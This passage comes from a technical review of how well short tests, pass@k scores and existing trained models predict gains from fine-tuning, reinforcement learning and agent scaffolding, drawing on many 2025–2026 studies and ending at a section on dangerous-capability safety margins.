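| Share of the full run's data | Correlation with the final score | R² |
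|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 1 percent | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 10 percent | 0.98 | 0.96 |

In this example, a run with one hundredth of the data captures most of the differences between models, even without extrapolating the learning curves. If all the models had the same slope, the score at the first test would predict the final score perfectly. Trainers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, so a completed short run can score differently from a long run stopped at the same point. A tester should therefore use the same kind of run for every model.

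A battery of tests is more useful when there are many tasks to forecast, because the same scores can be used in every forecast. Comparing 20 models on ten tasks would take 200 short training runs, but the battery would only have to be run once per model, or 20 times. A single run on mixed data, like Tiny-SFT, covers several tasks at once but may include too little training on each one to show whether a model could learn it. If someone has already published a fine-tuned version of a model, testing that version takes less compute than either kind of new run.

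The developer can give every model the battery, but should reserve some of the short runs for models with low scores. Limiting the runs to the highest scorers would save compute, but it would discard models that start low and learn fast, as 801-30B-A3B did on BFCL. It would also leave out models that score at chance, where short runs can reveal differences that the battery can't. Choosing the low scorers at random would let the developer estimate how often the battery misses a fast learner.

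## Predicting gains from reinforcement learning

SFT can teach a model a solution it would never have written, because the trainer supplies the solution. In RL, the model must produce a correct solution itself before training can reinforce it. A test for RL potential should therefore measure whether a model occasionally solves problems it usually gets wrong.

### Why RL needs occasional success

When all attempts at a problem get the same score, the problem contributes nothing to training. If the model succeeds with probability p and makes g attempts, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is

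1 − pᵍ − (1 − p)ᵍ

The table applies this to groups of eight attempts and compares the result with pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with mixed scores | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 83 percent | 100 percent |
| 1 percent | 7.7 percent | 92 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.8 percent | 23 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 0.08 percent | 2.5 percent |

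The average score, pass@1, is close to zero in the last three rows, but RL has about a hundred times as many useful groups when pass@1 is 1 percent as when it is 0.01 percent. Pass@256 shows this difference clearly.

Two models with the same pass@1 can also differ in how much they could learn from RL. Suppose one model always solves a tenth of a benchmark's problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem in a tenth of its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 10 percent. The first would learn nothing from RL on these problems, because its attempts at each one always get the same score, while the second could learn from all of them. Pass@64 distinguishes the two models, because the first scores 10 percent and the second 99.9 percent.

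A tester can estimate pass@k for every k up to n from a single set of n attempts. If c of them are correct, the estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. One correct attempt in 256 gives a pass@64 of 25 percent.

RL can fail even when the base model sometimes answers correctly. A model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and a checker that tests only the answer will reward it. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, in a simple setting, RL strengthens the flawed approach if the base model uses the correct approach too rarely.

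### Does RL only sharpen a model?

If RL can only make existing solutions more frequent, the base model's pass@k at a large k limits what RL can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, they found that RL models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

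Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems. They also tested a model trained on a stronger model's solutions. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so SFT of this kind can add solutions that RL did not.

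Even if the ceiling exists, it does not predict the gains from RL well by itself. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their 2025 paper on ProRL, a much longer course of RL. They say it expands the range of problems a model can solve. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) re-tested the ProRL model and eight others with stricter statistics. Only one of the nine clearly fell behind its base model at large k, and that result disappeared after a correction for testing many models.

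The length limit on answers strongly affected how base models compared with their RL versions. Base models tend to write longer answers, and answers that are cut off count as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the test cut off 30.6 percent of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but only 12.2 percent of those from DeepScaleR, the RL version that Luo, Tan and colleagues trained for $4,500. DeepScaleR never fell behind its base model at this limit, but it did at 32,000 tokens.

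Yang then tested four RL models at the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set. The table shows the change from each base model in percentage points.

| RL model | Parameters | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
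| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The losses at 128 attempts are statistically clear for the two small models, but the larger models show no clear loss. ProRL had a net loss because its base model solved 33 problems that ProRL never solved in 128 attempts, while ProRL solved about 11 that the base model never solved. On those 33 problems, ProRL usually finished its answer, and on a typical problem about half or more of its answers were the same wrong answer.

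The 11 new problems don't prove that ProRL learned something new, because a base model with a 0.5 percent success rate on a problem would fail all 128 attempts about half the time. But *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found, with 256 attempts, that some problems became solvable during RL while a larger number stopped being solvable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the losses. If a model uses the same specialized strategies for many problems, any shift of probability that raises pass@1 must make some problem harder.

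The effect of RL also depends on the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found that RL applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school problems. When they first trained the model with SFT on the same questions, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the earlier SFT causes this sharpening.

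Their results stop at 32 attempts, though, and losses may appear only with more attempts. Yang applied RL directly to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in four ways and tested the results on 3,000 problems. All four versions were ahead of the original model at 32 attempts and fell behind it at about 200. They were still behind at 4,096, but by only 10 to 17 problems. A version trained with SFT stayed ahead throughout.

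Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL's advantage in recalling facts shrinks as the number of attempts approaches 256, which suggests that the facts were already in the model. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small set of documents. When one search depended on the result of another, RL made more questions solvable than unsolvable, while SFT on matched data did the reverse. RL had no such effect on plain mathematics.

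The sharpening claim is roughly right for mathematics, since most of the gain comes from problems the base model could already sometimes solve. But it goes too far if it means that RL never extends what a model can solve. Pass@k is therefore a promising predictor of gains from RL, but not a safe upper bound on them.

### Choosing among versions of one model

Developers usually give a model SFT before RL, and they often choose the SFT version with the best score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice with more than a million GPU hours of training and evaluation. They fine-tuned the same starting models in many different ways, applied RL to the resulting models, and averaged pass@1 over seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained 43 percent of the variation in the score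 after RL.

Some kinds of SFT, such as repeating the same examples many times or training only on the shortest solutions, raise the score after SFT more than the score after RL. With Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, the score after SFT kept rising for four passes through the data, but the score after RL stopped improving after two passes.

Kang and colleagues tried two other predictors, pass@64 and the model's loss on held-out examples from the SFT data, which rises when the model has memorized its training examples. For each predictor, they fitted a straight line to a random half of the SFT versions and used it to predict the results of the other half. They repeated this 100 times, and the table gives the average R².

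| What differed between versions | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 | Average of the two new forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.58 | – | 0.92 | – |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.73 | – | 0.98 | – |

The largest improvement, 0.50, comes from held-out loss with Mistral. The new predictors replaced pass@1 in these forecasts, and the only combination averages the two new forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show how much either would add to a forecast that already used pass@1. Held-out loss is missing from the lower rows because it isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different kinds of examples.

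Some of the figures are also imprecise. For Mistral in the second row, R² had a standard error of 0.26 with held-out loss and 0.32 with pass@64. The predictor and the outcome came from the same seven benchmarks, so leaked questions or a model's usual answer format could have affected both. A third model, Qwen3-4B, scored nearly the same after RL whatever SFT it had received. The researchers left it out of these comparisons, so they cover only models whose scores after RL depended on the choice of SFT.

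In another experiment, choosing a model for RL by its pass@1 was worse than choosing at random. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with 1 to 5.8 passes of SFT on programming problems, using three random seeds for each amount. As the amount of SFT increased, pass@1 before RL rose from 15.1 to 18.7 percent, but the best pass@10 reached during RL fell from 80.6 to 48.1 percent. The rank correlation between these two scores was −0.75.

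Pass@64 barely differed between these versions, ranging from 89.7 to 93.2 percent. Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.69 with the result of RL. A model with low entropy tends to write nearly the same answer every time, so its eight attempts often get the same score. Aphale and Liu calculate that most groups of eight attempts have identical scores once the success rate falls below 8.3 percent. The version with the most SFT started above this level but fell to 2 percent during RL.

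The inversion may not be common. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B started far above the threshold, and its versions ranked in the same order before and after RL. Even for the Qwen model, the difference was much smaller in a separate test with 128 attempts per problem. In that test, pass@10 after RL was 59.7 percent for the version with the least SFT and 55.3 percent for the version with the most.

Larger models can have the same problem. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that scored higher on pass@1 after 16 passes of SFT than after eight, but its training then collapsed under RL. The model's developers now use pass@k and answer length to decide when to stop SFT.

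### RL on early pre-training checkpoints

Bansal and colleagues tested pass@k as a predictor of gains from RL on models at different stages of pre-training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints, and applied RL to each. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from about 2 to 18 percent. After 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL.

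Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and a harder competition benchmark. This supports using pass@k as a test that takes little compute, but the checkpoints came from a single run, so the number of pre-training tokens might have predicted the results just as well.

The same study shows that a higher starting score doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher on the competition problems before and after RL, but gained no more than the smaller model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training substantially increased its gain from RL.

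*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) tries to predict gains directly by scoring how ready a checkpoint is for RL. The score had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the gain. The score and the checkpoint's starting performance together had a correlation of about 0.73 with final performance.

The random seed also affected results for the earliest checkpoints. Some of the runs by Bansal and colleagues from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens did not improve at all, and the main results exclude those runs. Mao and colleagues similarly found that RL can succeed from a checkpoint without doing so reliably. A pass@k score may thus indicate that RL can work on a checkpoint, but not how often it will.

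### Which problems will improve

The base model's success rate on a problem is not enough to predict whether the model will learn to solve it. Yang found two problems from the 2024 AIME that ProRL's base model had each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

Duan measured how much of this variation is predictable. The study covers eight trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Sixteen are public models that different groups trained with RL or closely related methods. Duan made the other two by distilling one of those models. The base models usually attempted each problem 256 times, and the trained versions attempted it 64 times.

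The main analysis uses problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10 percent of attempts. The DeepSeek model had 156 such problems and the Qwen model had 249. For Qwen, Duan left out problems on which the base model often failed to state a final answer, because RL could raise scores on those problems by fixing the format.

Runs by different groups largely improved performance on the same problems. The noise ceiling, the highest correlation a predictor can be expected to reach, was 0.89 for one base model and 0.90 for the other. It was 0.89 for both on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions.

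These ceilings apply to gains averaged over several independent runs. In a single run of the Qwen model, 36 percent of the variation in gains was common to all runs. Averaging eight runs raises this share, called the reliability, to 8 × 0.36/(1 + 7 × 0.36), or 0.82. The ceiling of 0.90 is the square root of that figure. For one new run, a predictor of the common part could reach a correlation of only about √0.36, or 0.60.

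Duan then tested signals available before training. Several of them measure the probability the base model assigns to correct solutions written by a larger model. The table shows the signals' rank correlations with the average gain.

| Signal | DeepSeek model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average probability of the solution's tokens | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Probability of the whole solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
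| Probability of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Number of tokens outside the base model's top 16 | −0.51 | −0.10 |
| Larger model's success rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Best combination of all signals | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The larger model's success rate was the best signal for both base models, even though it doesn't require testing them. It may show whether models of that family can learn to solve a problem. Combining the signals did not improve the predictions, presumably because the signals overlap.

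On the problems in this table, the noise ceilings were 0.95 for the DeepSeek model and 0.91 for the Qwen model. The best signal captured 30% of the explainable variance for DeepSeek (0.52²/0.95²) and 24% for Qwen. When Duan predicted final accuracy, which includes the ability the model already had, these figures rose to 54% and 58%.

The analysis covers only problems that the base model solves up to 10 percent of the time, but this limit does not seem to fully explain why the success rate is a weak predictor of the gain. For the DeepSeek model, the correlation between the two was only 0.11 among problems with success rates between 10 and 50 percent. Above 50 percent it was −0.79, since problems that the model already solves leave little room for improvement. The success rate's correlation with final accuracy was 0.64 between 10 and 50 percent and 0.90 above 50 percent.

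### Using a model that someone has already trained

The gains of one existing trained version predicted those of a new run better than any signal available before the run. Duan held out each run in turn and compared its gains with those of a version from a different family of runs.

| Predictor of a new run's gains | DeepSeek model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| One existing trained version | 0.52 | 0.34 |
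| Larger model's success rate | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| All signals combined | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The existing version beat the best base-model signal for 17 of the 18 runs. Part of its advantage came from subtracting the same starting scores from both sets of gains. With separate starting samples, its correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, but the best alternative reached only 0.28 and 0.21. Using more versions helped, with diminishing returns. For the DeepSeek model, the correlation was 0.54 with one other run, 0.62 with two, 0.66 with four and 0.67 with seven.

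This method takes little compute if someone has already trained a version of the model with reinforcement learning. A developer about to release a new base model would have to train that version first.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) extends the idea to rewards that nobody has trained on yet. If a new reward is the average of two old ones, the formula given earlier for RL with a penalty implies that the new log-odds between two behaviors will be the average of the log-odds in the two trained models. Suppose training on one reward makes a good answer four times as likely as a bad one, and training on the other makes them equally likely. Training on the average reward should then make the good answer twice as likely as the bad one, since √(4 × 1) = 2. *PoEM* reports that an approximation based on existing models can also work when the new reward isn't an exact combination of old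 ones.

Trained versions of a different base model are much less useful. On 152 problems that both of Duan's base models sometimes solved, the two models' average gains correlated at only 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.42. Descriptions of the problems also helped little. Another language model labeled each problem's topic, number of steps, need for a key insight and other features, but all the labels together captured only 2 percent of the explainable variance. Gains from RL seem to depend on how a particular base model handles a problem, so a tester has to run that model.

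### From problems to models

Predicting which problems one model will improve on is different from predicting which of several models will improve most. Suppose a signal gives three problems the values 1, 2 and 3 for each of two models. The first model gains 0, 10 and 20 points on those problems, and the second gains 20, 30 and 40. The signal predicts the gains perfectly within each model, but it doesn't show that the second gains three times as much on average. A signal could also predict models' average gains well without identifying which problems improve.

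Duan's figures of 0.30 and 0.24 therefore don't measure how well a battery would work for choosing between different models. Neither do the high figures from Kang and colleagues, which come from comparing SFT versions of the same model.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They gave each model a short RL run that rewarded its own most common answer instead of the correct one. This usually helps at first, but eventually the model becomes confident in wrong answers. The researchers counted the steps until the reward's accuracy fell below 1 percent. Models that took more steps to reach that point gained more from ordinary RL, and the step count predicted the gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. The short runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66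 billion for full RL on all seven models.

Seven models from three families is a very small sample. Three of them collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195, so the result may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. The study also measured gains on the 2024 AIME, where even training with random rewards raised one Qwen model's score by 10 points.

Both of Duan's base models have 1.5 billion parameters, and nearly all the evidence on predicting RL comes from mathematics. Yang's results for 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models differ at large k. Results for programming agents may differ more, since these agents have to carry out many steps with tools. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, tested base models with 30 and 120 billion parameters on predicting unseen code and tracking changes to files, much as Cursor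 did before it chose Kimi K2.5. The scores did not correlate with performance on software tasks after SFT closely enough to guide the team's choices, so the team instead compared models after identical short SFT runs.

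## Predicting what scaffolding adds

Scaffolding doesn't change a model's weights, so it raises scores by making better use of what the model can already do. For example, a model that makes arithmetic mistakes can call a calculator, and a model working on a task too long for its context window can keep notes in a file. The scaffold can also make the model plan before it acts, try several times, or check its work before answering.

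METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, according to its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

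### Retries and checkers

Retries are the part of scaffolding whose effect is easiest to calculate. If a checker always recognizes a correct answer, the success rate within k attempts is the model's pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ when each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. At p = 0.3, five attempts raise the success rate from 30 to 83 percent. Most tasks have no checker this reliable, though programming tasks with good automatic tests come close.

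The gain is smaller if the model never solves some of the tasks, perhaps because it lacks a necessary fact. If it solves half of the tasks 60 percent of the time and never solves the other half, its average is still 30 percent, but five attempts raise that only to 49 percent.

Checkers also make mistakes. If a checker accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, the first answer it accepts is correct with probability

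pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

With p = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the success rate cannot exceed 0.27/0.41, or 66 percent, no matter how many retries are allowed. Five attempts give 61 percent.

Without a checker, the scaffold can make several attempts and submit the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the most common answer in five attempts is right 68 percent of the time. But if the model gives the right answer only 40 percent of the time, this method lowers its success rate to 32 percent.

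Some tasks allow no retries. METR (2024) had trouble finding published scaffolds to compare with its own, partly because some assume that the model can submit several answers and get feedback on each. In METR's 2026 tests, one task allowed only a limited number of queries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, running in the company's own scaffold, Claude Code, several times used up most of them with a script that didn't print the results.

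The gain from retries thus depends on the task and the checker as well as the model. Tests given to the model alone can estimate p, but not a or b.

### Early forecasts of agents' scores

In 2024 Ruan and colleagues used the components they had extracted from ordinary benchmarks to forecast how well chat models would do as agents. They fitted the forecast to weaker models and tested it on the top tenth. These were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard, a similar collection. The forecasts were close to the actual scores, even though the tested models scored more than 10 points above the models used in the fit. Programming skill had a large weight in both forecasts.

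Three forecasts about two models are not much evidence. The scaffold was also part of each benchmark, and the weaker models had already used it, so Ruan and colleagues only had to forecast the effect of a better model.

They tested their forecasts of prompting techniques on many more models. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, they compared direct answers, step-by-step reasoning, and a vote among five reasoned answers. For each method, they fitted a separate curve to 47 weaker base models and used it to forecast the scores of 30 stronger ones. These forecasts were more accurate than those based on model size or training computation. The difference between two methods' curves is the predicted gain from using one method instead of the other. In the fitted curves, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning grows considerably as models get stronger, while the benefit of voting grows less.

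This is good evidence that a technique's effect on weak models can predict its effect on stronger ones. But a forecaster has to know the technique and try it on the weak models first.

### A forecast for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes forecasts that can be tested against later results. It uses a straight line to predict a leading model's Elo rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score. The Elo ratings come from people's choices between pairs of answers on the website Chatbot Arena.

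They made separate forecasts for simple and highly developed scaffolds. For the simple case, they ran 17 models in a scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. For the highly developed case, they added the best published results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent in their scaffold and 62.2 percent in the best public one at the time.

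*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, reports scores for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports a score for the next version, Opus 4.6.

| Scaffold | Forecast for January 2026 | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 54 percent | 76.8 percent (Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent) |
| Best available | 87 percent | 77.6 percent (Opus 4.5 in OpenHands), 80.8 percent (Opus 4.6) |

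The forecast for simple scaffolds was about 23 points too low, and the forecast for the best ones was 6 to 9 points too high. When Pimpale and colleagues tested their method on older question-answering benchmarks, its typical error was 9.5 points. The error for the best scaffolds was therefore about as large as expected, but the error for simple scaffolds was much larger. The predicted difference between simple and elaborate scaffolds was 33 points, but the actual difference for Opus 4.5 was less than one point.

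Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the effect of training models to reason at length before answering. A model trained this way can plan and check its work without a scaffold prompting it to, which probably explains much of the error. But the comparison isn't exact, because Mini-SWE-agent is not the scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used and may be a better one, even though it has only about 100 lines of code.

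Their forecast for the best scaffolds also depends on how much work people put into scaffolds for each benchmark. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts were 55 and 66 percent. Pimpale and colleagues attribute the small difference to how little work people had put into Cybench so far.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Several recent studies keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold, and some find very large effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent in a scaffold built for software work and 34 percent in a general-purpose one. OpenAI's o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in the general-purpose scaffold.

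*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that when a model appears on the SWE-bench leaderboard with two or more scaffolds, its highest and lowest scores differ by a median of 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 63.4 percent across nine scaffolds. The choice of scaffold doesn't explain all of this variation, because repeat entries of the same model and scaffold also differed, by a median of 5.4 points. In one case the difference was 23 points, perhaps because the developers had improved the scaffold between entries.

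Other studies find almost no effect. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. It measured the length of the tasks each model could complete, based on how long they take people. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

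*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports on three open models that each attempted 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The task accounted for 32 percent of the variation in success, the model for 2.7 percent and the scaffold for 0.3 percent. If about half the attempts succeeded, the standard deviation would be roughly 8 percentage points between models and 3 between scaffolds. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly reports that success differed by at most 8 points, while token use differed by up to 40-fold.

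These results conflict less than they seem to, because the losses of 34 and 48 points came from moving a model out of a scaffold built for the task, while the small differences are between scaffolds that all suit programming. Evidently, switching from a good scaffold to a bad one can lower a model's score far more than switching between two good ones changes it. METR noticed this in 2024, when the same model did worse with two well-known public scaffolds than with METR's own most basic one.

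In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models with three scaffolds, sensitivity to scaffolding did not fall steadily as models got stronger. Starace had preregistered the prediction that stronger models would need less help. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, excluding attempts affected by a software bug, accuracy varied across scaffolds by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for the weaker Sonnet 4.6 and only 6 for GPT-5.5.

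The experiment may exaggerate the effect of scaffolds that plan. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so a scaffold could supply planning that the models would normally do themselves. ReAct also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds.

### A new model in a known scaffold

A simple formula separates the two things a forecaster might not know:

score = overall average + scaffold effect + model effect

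If a scaffold has already been tested with other models, their results give an estimate of its effect, and the forecaster only needs to estimate the new model's effect. If the scaffold usually adds 10 points and the new model scores 5 points above average elsewhere, the forecast is 15 points above average. *Coding Agents Have Converged* fits this additive formula to 20 scores from seven models and ten scaffolds, with an R² of 0.989. The R² is high partly because the formula has 16 constants to fit to only 20 scores. It would reach an R² of about 0.79 on average even if the scores were random.

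The formula fails when a scaffold suits some models better than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested for this on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard by estimating how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark where agents reproduce published research, but 0.15 on one that tests web browsing. These figures are uncertain because most of the benchmarks have only two scaffolds. The 95 percent interval for web browsing runs from nearly 0 to 0.58.

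Adding tasks can't remove this disagreement between scaffolds, which acts like noise in a ranking of models. If its variance equals that of the model effects, the ranking's reliability with unlimited tasks is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. A battery that measured the model effects perfectly would then correlate at only 0.71 (√0.5) with scores in any single scaffold. In the data that Hardy and colleagues studied, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. A tester who wants to know how a model will do across scaffolds should therefore spend the money on more scaffolds rather than more tasks.

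Estimating model effects separately from scaffold effects helps with prediction. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates with rankings on four agent benchmarks not used in the fit. The average Kendall coefficient was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of each model's scores. Three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models.

A forecaster can predict fairly well how new models will rank in a known scaffold if the scaffold treats models alike. Their actual scores are harder to predict, as the 23-point error for simple scaffolds shows. Once a model exists, there is often little need for a forecast, because running the model in a known scaffold is affordable. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on a set of benchmarks from the same leaderboard at roughly $800.

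### Gains measured in training computation

A forecast of what future scaffolds will add needs a way to compare past gains on different benchmarks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches some score with the help of a technique, and a model without it would need C′ to reach the same score, then

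compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate the gain from many techniques, including fine-tuning. A gain of 5 means that the technique helps as much as using five times the training computation. Most gains were above 5, and some were above 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Tools such as a calculator and a search engine | 1 (no gain) to more than 20, depending on the task | About the same |
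| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on several benchmarks | 10 times |
| Agent that searches through possible programs | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | 80 times |
| Trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |

Many of the figures are lower bounds. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters and the checker beat one with 175 billion that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the checker's gain is equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in training computation. For other techniques, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation. In one case, 200 times the computation raised a score by 20 points, and a better checker raised it by 8. The better checker was therefore equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200^(8/20), or about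 8.

This calculation depends heavily on how much extra training raises the score. If 200 times the computation had raised it by only 4 points, the same 8-point improvement would count as a gain of 200², or 40,000. A large gain may therefore mean only that more training does little for that benchmark, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning on scientific papers combined with voting, and considered some of their estimates implausibly high.

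The measure works least well for scaffolding. If a model can't do a task such as playing the video game Minecraft at all without a scaffold, there is no C′ for comparison. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for many of the scaffolds they reviewed.

Later work has not produced a tested forecast from the measure. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* tries to predict gains in these units but is, by its own account, incomplete and partly guesswork. Ruan and colleagues developed a related scale, which expresses a model's ability as the amount of computation one of Meta's Llama 2 models would need to match it.

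METR's 2024 experiment instead compared gains with the difference between two generations of models. On METR's tasks, OpenAI's fine-tuning had raised GPT-4's success rate from 5 to 30 percent, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's work on prompts, tools and a trained model that chose among eight possible actions added another 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Techniques with large published gains may add much less to a model whose developer has already trained it to act as an agent.

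### Scaffolds that nobody has built yet

New scaffolds appear quickly. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, had results for 50 agents when it opened in October 2025. Over the next three and a half months, people added 51 more, using 17 kinds of scaffold that none of the first 50 had used.

Ndzomga used these results and seven other benchmarks to test forecasts for unfamiliar scaffolds. The method runs an agent on some of a benchmark's tasks and predicts its score on the whole benchmark from the results of earlier agents. The table gives averages across benchmarks, using the best way of choosing tasks for each.

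| Left out of the fit | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Every agent with the same scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |

With an unfamiliar scaffold, the method still ranked agents well but predicted their scores less accurately. The good rankings are consistent with Hardy and colleagues' findings. Ndzomga ranked complete agents, each a model in a particular scaffold, and Hardy and colleagues also found such rankings very reliable. Their low figures are for whether models keep the same order when the scaffold changes.

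Even this test requires someone to build the new scaffold and run it on part of the benchmark. For a scaffold that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster has only the record of earlier ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores in nine scaffolds spanned 29.8 points. If scaffolds' scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst of nine averages about three standard deviations, so the standard deviation here is about 10 points. The best of nine should then be about 15 points above the average scaffold, and the best of a hundred about 25, so ninety-one more scaffolds would add about 10 points to the best score.

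That estimate assumes that future scaffolds will resemble the nine already built. But a new scaffold can give a model a tool that no earlier one had. In 2023, for example, Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware, and the resulting agent could plan and carry out the synthesis of several chemicals. Scores from scaffolds without that hardware could not have shown how much it would add.

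## Dangerous capabilities: safety margins and direct elicitation

A developer who misjudges how well a model will write code after fine-tuning may pick the wrong starting model. But if the developer misjudges how well the model could help someone make a biological weapon, they can't undo the mistake once the weights are public. Forecasts of dangerous abilities therefore need a safety margin, and the validity coefficient determines how large it must be.

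### How far below the threshold

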